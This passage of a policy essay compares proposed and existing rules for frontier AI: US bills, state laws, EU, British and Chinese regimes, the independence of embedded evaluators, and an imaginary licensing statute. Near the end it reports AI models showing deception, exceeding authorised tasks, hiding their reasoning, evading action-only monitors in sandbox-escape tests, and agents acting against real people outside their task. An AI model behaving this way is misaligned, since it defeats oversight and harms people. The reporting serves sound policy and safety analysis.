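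The oldest is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In the July text, a developer's duties depend on its size:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations must publish a report on each new model.
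- A company that has also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.
- A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must have an independent organisation assess whether it is controlling catastrophic risks.

The Commerce Department would license these independent organisations, but developers would not need a licence. An assessor would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks, given how likely and how large each was. Nobody has reliable figures for either, so two careful assessors could easily disagree. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve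 a weapon, a crime or cyberattack that the model carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

Companies could release models without permission, but the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension could stop the model's development, its release and its use inside the company. It would also cover modified versions and later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs.

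The Secretary could act on a preliminary view, usually after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. With a single full finding, the Secretary could therefore keep a model out of use for up to 135 days, counting the provisional period. The company could ask for an expedited hearing, and a court could suspend the order or set it aside. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days.

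Trahan published a summary of a revised version in November, but Obernolte has not formally joined it. Hashim and colleagues consider the new version the least prescriptive of the three bills, because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act is stricter. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of it on 19 November. Jacobs says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that "no industry gets to police itself". The discussion draft that followed would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

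The draft would also let the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would let the center ban fully automated AI research. They call the draft the strongest of the three bills but object to its timetable. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

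Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require approval before the release of any advanced model, and is the only one of the three with a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues observe that it would in effect formalise what the administration is already doing. Approval at release would not by itself cover models kept for internal use, which the SAFE AI Act would cover.

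The AI Kill Switch Act, a more limited bill introduced in July, deals only with emergencies. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain situations, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

### The Senate draft and Anthropic's own bill

In September, John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, tried to negotiate a Senate bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes its terms, as given to Reuters by aides and others. Developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. The talks had stalled by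 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The threshold for harm was the same as in the FRONTIER Act: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

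Safety advocates were furious about the draft, which Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said made him "viscerally angry". Critics argued that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop than the FRONTIER Act would, and Hashim also objected that outside evaluators would not need a licence. Anthropic said the wording of the part that overrode some state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

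Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved, since it had lost two products in June without a court hearing. But it would also have been the company resisting the government's petition, and a model already causing harm might have kept running while lawyers prepared their arguments. The FRONTIER Act handles this more sensibly by letting the Secretary act first for a short period and giving the company a hearing soon afterwards.

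### State laws and employees who speak up

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have required developers to assess the risks of their most powerful models, with outside audits, before releasing them. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. In September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

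California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. No official approves the company or its models, and each company largely writes the standard it must meet.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. The legislature passed a version that would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

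California's SB 53 gives some engineers part of the protection that a professional licence is supposed to provide. Frontier developers may not punish certain employees for telling the authorities or a manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger while working on a model's speed may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

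That general law also protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal. Because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, an engineer in California could probably refuse an instruction that plainly violated the framework. She would have much less protection if the framework allowed the risk, or if the company changed the framework first. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provision, so employees in New York depend on the state's general labour law.

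### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union's AI Act applies stricter rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American and Californian threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, but does not need the Commission's approval before release. The Commission can later require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and since August 2026 has been able to fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts.

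Britain has relied on voluntary agreements, under which its AI Security Institute tests models before release. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but those rules have not become law.

China comes closest to requiring approval. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public but exempt research and internal use. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, companies wait for the regulator to register a model before they launch it. Much of the assessment concerns political and other forbidden content.

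| Measure and status | What needs permission | Who decides | Standard and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (in force) | Nothing in law; in practice, the release of some models | The NSA director decides which models are covered | Classified tests; no right of appeal in the order |
| Export controls on Anthropic (12 June to 1 July) | Public access to two models | Commerce Department | National security; very limited court review |
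| FRONTIER Act, July text (not passed) | Nothing in advance, but a model can be suspended | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk; expedited hearing, then the courts |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | A model must meet federal standards | Commerce Department | Standards still to be written; sponsors promise due process |
| MONITOR Act (introduced 3 December) | Release of an advanced model | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Evaluation with the help of independent verifiers |
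| Senate draft (stalled) | Nothing in advance, but a release can be blocked | Federal government | Whether the model is unsafe; challenge in federal court |
| Anthropic's draft (under revision) | Nothing in advance, but a model can be blocked | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophe, which the government must prove |
| SB 53, California (in force) | Nothing | The attorney general can sue | Statutory duties and the company's own framework; the courts |
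| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Nothing | The attorney general can sue | Statutory duties and the company's own framework; the courts |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Nothing in advance, but a model can be recalled | European Commission | Systemic risk; EU courts |
| United Kingdom | Nothing | Companies agree to testing | No statutory standard |
| China's interim measures (in force) | Public launch of many AI services | Cyberspace Administration | Security and content rules; no special appeal |

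### The objections to approval before release

The most serious objection is that approval gives too much power to whoever grants it. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticises Executive Order 14409 for resting on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. In Conner's examples, a president could secretly let his own party's national committee use a new model before an election and deny it to the other party's, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival his family had invested in.

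Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to give the president a clear and temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. A statute would also make the power easier to defend in court, because the Supreme Court expects clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic and political importance.

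A second difficulty is the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that require official permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for licensing films, partly because a cinema owner had to go to court to overturn a refusal. The Court held that the censor must go to court promptly and prove that the film was unprotected.

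Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, raised this objection to export controls in the 1990s, when he challenged the government's demand that he obtain an export licence before publishing an encryption program. A panel of federal appeal judges ruled in his favour in 1999, treating the program's source code as speech. The court then withdrew the ruling so that more judges could hear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did.

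These cases probably do not rule out requiring approval for AI models. An algorithm that a person writes and others can read has a good claim to be speech, but a model's trained parameters have a weaker one because nobody writes them individually and hardly anyone can read them. Courts would also be more likely to accept a test of whether a model can break into a power station than a test of the political views it expresses. Conner worries that a secret process could conceal a political test, with officials demanding changes to a model's output before they let the company release it. Published standards and a prompt hearing would reduce that danger and make the law easier to defend. The July text of the FRONTIER Act is much stronger in this respect than the present framework.

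Economists and smaller companies worry instead that approval will protect the firms already at the top. In 2023, critics suspected Altman of wanting this protection. Kristian Stout, of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), welcomed the 2026 order's rejection of mandatory licensing. But in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), he warned that classified tests and federal decisions could still become gatekeeping that favoured incumbents.

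Size thresholds are a reasonable answer. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a new company training its first frontier model would not need a yearly audit until it had spent $1 billion and taken in $50 million. Companies known to the government would still have some advantages. If officials help choose the "trusted partners" who can use a model early, those partners gain weeks to build products or repair their own security before competitors can, and a company that wasn't invited might not find out why.

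### Licensing an AI system as a clinician

In November 2025 Eric Bressman and three co-authors proposed in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that some clinical AI systems should themselves hold a licence, as doctors and nurses do. The US Food and Drug Administration usually authorises medical software for a stated purpose, such as finding signs of a stroke on a scan. A system based on a large language model can take a history, suggest a diagnosis and recommend treatment for almost any complaint, so its purpose is hard to state in advance.

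Their alternative is modeled on how doctors qualify. The system would show that it was competent, work under supervision at first and stay within a defined scope of practice. A licensing body would continue to check its performance and could discipline it.

Licensing AI systems to practise medicine is attractive because doctors already know a good deal about what safe practice looks like, and patients' results would show whether the system was working. Suspending a licence would also stop every copy of a system at once. But examinations designed for people assume abilities that a 25-year-old candidate almost certainly has, such as noticing that a patient is too confused to answer, and an AI system might pass without them. A substantial update could also change the system's behaviour enough to require a new test. The threat of losing a career is supposed to make doctors careful, but with an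 AI system the threat of losing the licence would have to deter the company instead.

American states have already taken opposite positions on AI in health care. In August 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy, although licensed therapists may use it for administrative and some supporting tasks. The state department that licenses professionals enforces the ban, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. A few months later Utah let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor approving each one. Doctors would first review 250 renewals in each class of medicine, which is close to the supervised practice that Bressman and his co-authors had in mind.

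## Who could examine AI developers without serving their interests?

An approval, audit or licence is only as reliable as the judgement of whoever issues it, and few people can judge frontier AI work. Most of them work for frontier developers. The rest usually need a developer's permission to see an unreleased model or the records of its training. Governments can demand answers but have few staff who know what to ask. California's SB 53 lets companies write their own safety frameworks because they "hold much of the relevant technical expertise", according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report. Parliament had a similar problem in 1815 and put the Society of Apothecaries, a guild that sold drugs, in charge of examining apothecaries.

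### Four routes to capture

Capture is the state in which a regulator serves the interests of those it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation out and shape it for their own benefit. It doesn't take a bribe. An examiner can lose independence in several ordinary ways:

- Funding: the firms pay, and a harsh report may end the contract.
- Recruitment: examiners come from the firms, hope to work there later or have friends there.
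- Access: the firm decides what the examiner sees and can stop cooperating.
- Control of publication: the firm can remove or delay what the examiner wants to say.

The Carnegie report shows how small the field is. One of its thirteen writers has since joined Anthropic, and another the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53. One of its advisers is now at OpenAI. Nothing suggests that these moves affected the report, but any examining body would recruit from the same few hundred people and lose staff to the same employers.

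### The firms themselves

Developers already examine their own models, sometimes to their own disadvantage. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

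Outsiders could confirm that the model was not released. To check the decision, they would have needed the test results, the standard as it stood before the tests, and records of whether staff kept using the model internally. The decision was also fairly easy, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. It would be harder to withhold a model that customers loved but that endangered people who didn't use it.

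A company can also be right about its model without giving others good reason to believe it. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the argument and found that it did not support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests.

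### Evaluators admitted by contract

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise.

Anthropic's first partner was Accenture, a consulting firm. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, though it thinks the money should come from a common pool or from government (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming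 tool. A month later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said that to be independent, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive losing the contract, but it is an awkward fit for these criteria.

METR is a better fit because it takes no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of the models for its work. In October six of its staff moved into Anthropic's offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto what they publish, though it can require some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). These terms improve on the older ones described in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes,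 2026), under which Anthropic could have blocked METR's entire review, though it removed nothing.

METR's most important work so far examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI helps build its successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026) reports that the investigation took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised it.

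In its August risk report, Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in a private version was just below two, and the company considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed that threshold already.

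Without METR, the public would probably not have learned any of this, but readers have to take much of it on trust. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, since publishing details that speed up AI research would spread the danger METR was there to assess. But a developer could give the same reason to hide something embarrassing, and readers can't tell whether that happened here. METR was at least able to list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

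OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models' behaviour or inner workings. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* let it redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), let OpenAI ask it to remove evidence behind a conclusion, though not merely because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

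Transluce has six weeks for its embedded assessment of OpenAI and takes no payment. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides each request for more access. Transluce can appeal to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive an unredacted report. The worst restriction is a ban on publishing results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use, because the public has no other way to examine them.

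Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise. He also suspects that Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, is closer to a contractor than an examiner.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from examining Anthropic. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic can end its access at any time, which a bank cannot do to its supervisor.

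METR has twice criticised Anthropic's risk reports in public, which is the best reply to the charge about social ties. The point about authority is harder to answer, because neither criticism stopped a release and nobody knows what would happen if METR concluded that a model worth billions of dollars was too dangerous to use. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

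Legal authority alone does not prevent capture, though. Supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had legal powers that METR lacks, but they missed a great deal before the financial crisis. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why. Employees told him that colleagues who worked inside the banks deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up.

Evaluators also disagree about what their job should be. Apollo wants developers to make specific safety claims that outsiders can confirm or refute. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, thinks the companies' current claims are too vague for that, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra wants evaluators to investigate open questions as scientists do and publish as much evidence as they can.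 Other researchers could then judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra's approach seems right for now. The Society's examiners could mark a translated prescription right or wrong, but an evaluator who certifies a frontier model as controllable is giving an opinion, and readers need to see the grounds for it.

### Verifiers licensed by the state

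Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed a market in regulation. She developed the idea for AI in 2019 with Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. The government would decide what outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents. It would license private regulators, and each developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to meet the government's targets better and more cheaply, and could pay enough to recruit people the government could not afford. The government would need to understand only whether the regulators were meeting its targets.

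California considered a voluntary version in 2025. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm the model caused. The bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee and did not become law. Critics objected to giving companies a legal shield in return for a certificate from a body they had chosen and paid. The FRONTIER Act keeps the idea of licensed private assessors, without that shield.

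Developers who can choose their verifier may choose a lenient one. English medicine had this problem after 1858, when a candidate could qualify through any of nineteen bodies. Reformers complained that the bodies were making their examinations easier to attract more fees. Before the financial crisis of 2008, a bank that issued mortgage securities could likewise choose which agency rated its securities, and many of the securities with the highest rating collapsed.

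An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests how to reduce the problem. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories cut their pollution.

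An AI law could copy the assignment of auditors and the pooled fee, but repeating the measurements would be harder. A second auditor can put a probe in the same chimney, but evaluators disagree about which tests of a frontier model are informative. Hadfield's scheme also needs outcomes that the government can observe. It could work well for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents to count. But if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened, careless and careful verifiers will have the same record until one occurs.

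### A government institute

A public institute would not need to charge developers a fee. Britain's AI Security Institute is arguably the most successful example. It had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025 and hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which few government bodies have managed. But it has no statutory right to access models. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the companies that had promised early access had yet to provide it. The companies later became more cooperative, but the institute still depends on their goodwill, which gives it a reason to be careful about what it publishes.

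The institute also belongs to a department that wants AI companies to invest in Britain. In February 2025 that department signed an agreement with Anthropic on using the company's models in public services. In the United States, the Commerce Department describes its Center for AI Standards and Innovation as industry's main point of contact in government. These arrangements don't prove that either body has been lenient, but combining promotion with regulation has caused concern before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split up its functions because of concern about the conflict.

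Finding independent staff would remain a problem even with better laws. A government can bar examiners from joining a developer for a year or two after they leave, a restriction that regulators in other industries often face. But fewer good people will take the job if the ban is longer.

### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. About every two years, INPO sends a team, including staff borrowed from other plants, to observe each plant for around two weeks. It then grades the plant from 1 to 5. For many years, INPO's president announced the grades at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, so they all knew whose plants were badly run.

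Companies submitted to this because one company's mistake could ruin the others. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. An accident anywhere could have led the government to close every reactor. A federal law also made all the operators contribute if an accident's damages exceeded the owner's insurance. The industry's mutual insurer later tied its premiums to INPO's grades.

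The record is encouraging. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. Not all of this improvement was due to INPO, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules and operators earned more when their reactors kept running. Both INPO and the NRC failed to catch the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where by 2002 acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor vessel's lid.

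Peach Bottom, the plant that the NRC closed in 1987 after finding operators asleep, is the best evidence of how much INPO relied on the state. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, but the owner changed little until the closure. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing account of the management, and the top executives soon left. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depended on the NRC's backing. The NRC keeps its own inspectors at every plant and can shut a reactor whatever grade INPO has given it.

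INPO's reports are secret, on the theory that plant staff will speak more freely to inspectors who do not publish. A campaign group sued to see the NRC's copies, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that they could stay confidential. Cotra wants nearly the opposite for AI. Secrecy was easier to accept in the nuclear industry because a public regulator could read the reports, inspect the same plants and publish its own findings. No public body can yet do that at Anthropic or OpenAI.

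AI developers have some of the same reasons to police one another, since a disaster at one could bring a ban on all. But American electricity companies in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies, so a plant in Georgia lost nothing by teaching one in Illinois how to avoid a fault. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because competitors might learn from it, and it would find an inspectorate staffed by those competitors even harder to accept.

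### Who pays, who appoints and who can overrule

| Examiner | Who pays | Who appoints | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Apothecaries, 1815 | Candidates, when they pass | The Society's governing council | No outside body |
| The developer itself | The developer | Its executives | Its executives and board |
| Evaluators admitted by contract | The developer, or donors if the evaluator refuses payment | The developer chooses the organisation | The developer can ignore the findings |
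| Licensed verifiers | The developer | The developer, from a list the state approves | The state can withdraw the verifier's licence |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Ministers or officials | Ministers; a developer can refuse access if testing is voluntary |
| INPO | Nuclear operators | A board drawn mainly from the operators | The NRC can close a plant regardless |

The Society had an incentive to pass weak candidates, since it received a fee for each candidate it passed and nothing for those it failed. Yet by the early 1830s it was failing nearly one in five. Candidates who wanted to practise lawfully as apothecaries could not go to another examiner, so the Society lost little business by being strict. A developer that can choose its evaluator has much more influence over it than those candidates had over the Society, even if the developer doesn't pay the evaluator.

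The best available examiner would therefore be assigned by a regulator, funded by a levy on all frontier developers, and legally entitled to see internal models. The examiner would decide what to publish, and a developer that wanted something removed would have to persuade the regulator that the detail was dangerous or a genuine trade secret. The regulator would need the power to stop a model, since INPO achieved little at Peach Bottom until the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. Someone would also have to oversee the regulator, as lay members and an outside authority now oversee the regulator of Britain's doctors.

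Finding qualified examiners would be harder than writing the rules. Eugene Wilkinson, the first president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), had been the first captain of the *Nautilus*, the world's first nuclear submarine, and many of his staff also came from the Navy. They had run reactors for years without working for the companies they inspected. Frontier AI has no comparable source of independent experts, because almost everyone who has trained a frontier model learned to do it at one of the companies that would need examining.

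## What would happen if the clauses of 1815 were applied to frontier AI teams?

Many of the faults of the Apothecaries Act came from particular clauses that a drafter could write differently today. The imaginary statute below copies the 1815 design as closely as the subject allows, with the United States in place of England and Wales. The fine of $2,500 is very roughly what the original £20 would be worth now.

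*Frontier AI Engineers Act 2027 (imaginary)*

1. From 1 August 2027 nobody may practise as a frontier AI engineer in the United States without a certificate from the Society of Frontier AI Engineers. A frontier AI engineer is a person who builds a frontier model.
2. Twelve members of the Society shall examine each candidate in the science and practice of building frontier models safely.
3. A candidate must be at least 21 and have served an apprenticeship of at least five years to a frontier AI engineer.
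4. Any person who assists a frontier AI engineer must hold an assistant's certificate.
5. Anyone practising on 1 August 2027 may continue for life without a certificate.
6. Nothing in this Act affects the business of publishing open-weight models, or any work done abroad.
7. Anyone who practises without a certificate forfeits $2,500 for each offence, half of it to the informer, and may not sue for payment.

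### Clause 1: what counts as building a frontier model

Parliament never defined an apothecary, and the courts took decades to do it. Without a definition, the exemptions were unclear too. In October 1815 the editor of *Medical and Philosophical Intelligence* complained that the druggists' clause was too vague until someone had defined the apothecary's art. Clause 1 at least attempts a definition, but it depends on what counts as a frontier model, which a drafter could define by computing power, capability or spending.

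Computing power is the easiest test to apply, because a company can work out the number of operations before it starts training, but a fixed number goes out of date. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take an eighth as many in two years, or 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the same engineers could then build it without a licence.

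According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason Anthropic's models are improving faster. A threshold based only on the number of computing operations would have missed whatever was causing the faster improvement. It would also miss people who take a finished model and make it more capable with better tools or a little more training. Congress could keep lowering the threshold, but as chips get cheaper, each cut would cover more universities and small companies.

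Capability is closer to what people fear, but nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained it, so an engineer might discover a year into her work that she had needed a licence. The abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure as they grow, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR and Anthropic have already disagreed over whether the company's July models had reached its early warning threshold, and a court would struggle to convict anyone on that kind of evidence.

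Auditors can check spending, but the total depends on what they count. The Chinese developer DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its V3 model, released in 2024, cost about $5.6 million, excluding research and earlier experiments. A spending test could miss a team that cheaply copies methods other companies paid to discover.

"Building" is as hard to define as "frontier model". Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, raises this problem for proposals to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces better AI. He asks whether a ban would cover using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or letting an agent run the experiments and pick the best results. Under Clause 1, it would be similarly unclear whether people who collect data or design tests are "building" a model.

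A workable definition of a frontier team would probably presume that teams above a set level of computing power or spending are covered, and let a regulator add others on evidence of capability. The European Commission has a similar power over models under the AI Act. The statute could then list the tasks that require a certificate, such as starting a training run or approving a safety test. This would give the regulator a lot of discretion over who may work. A small company near the threshold could not be sure from one year to the next whether its staff were breaking the law.

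### Clause 2: what the examiners could ask

The Society of Apothecaries could examine candidates on drugs because there was an official book of recipes. The closest thing in AI safety is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with contributions from more than a hundred experts. Much of its second edition, published in February 2026, describes what researchers do not know. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A candidate could learn all this without getting better at building a safe model.

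What researchers know can also become outdated. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. In another test, AISI told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), and recent models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions.

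In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had expected. An engineer who qualified in 2025 by learning to read a model's reasoning would already need to relearn part of her job, and she would have no proven replacement method to learn. AISI thinks other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning, and its *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

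The best public examiners are still learning too. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI had given the agents internet access to give them the tools a real attacker has. It paused its riskiest tests of this kind. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute resumed most testing around the start of October, with tighter control of internet access and live monitoring of each test.

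That incident does suggest a subject for an examination, which could reasonably require engineers to know how to cut a training system off from the internet, restrict what an agent may touch, watch for unauthorised activity and report it. Lorica is sceptical of most new regulation, but he calls much of training security "basic hygiene" and would support concrete requirements for it. These skills are the field's closest equivalent to the midwife's clean hands. But an engineer who applied them perfectly could still train a model that nobody can control once it is in use.

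In October 2026 AISI was still hoping to help establish practices that might later become formal standards. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explains that progress has outpaced several existing ones. So for now, a sensible drafter would confine the examination to security, test design and incident handling, and let the examiners revise the syllabus every year. The certificate would mean much less than its name suggests, but employers, customers and perhaps judges would be tempted to treat it as proof that the holder builds safe models.

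### Clause 3: five years with a master

An apprentice who finished a five-year term in December 2026 would have started nearly a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so hardly anyone there could have served the full term under one employer.

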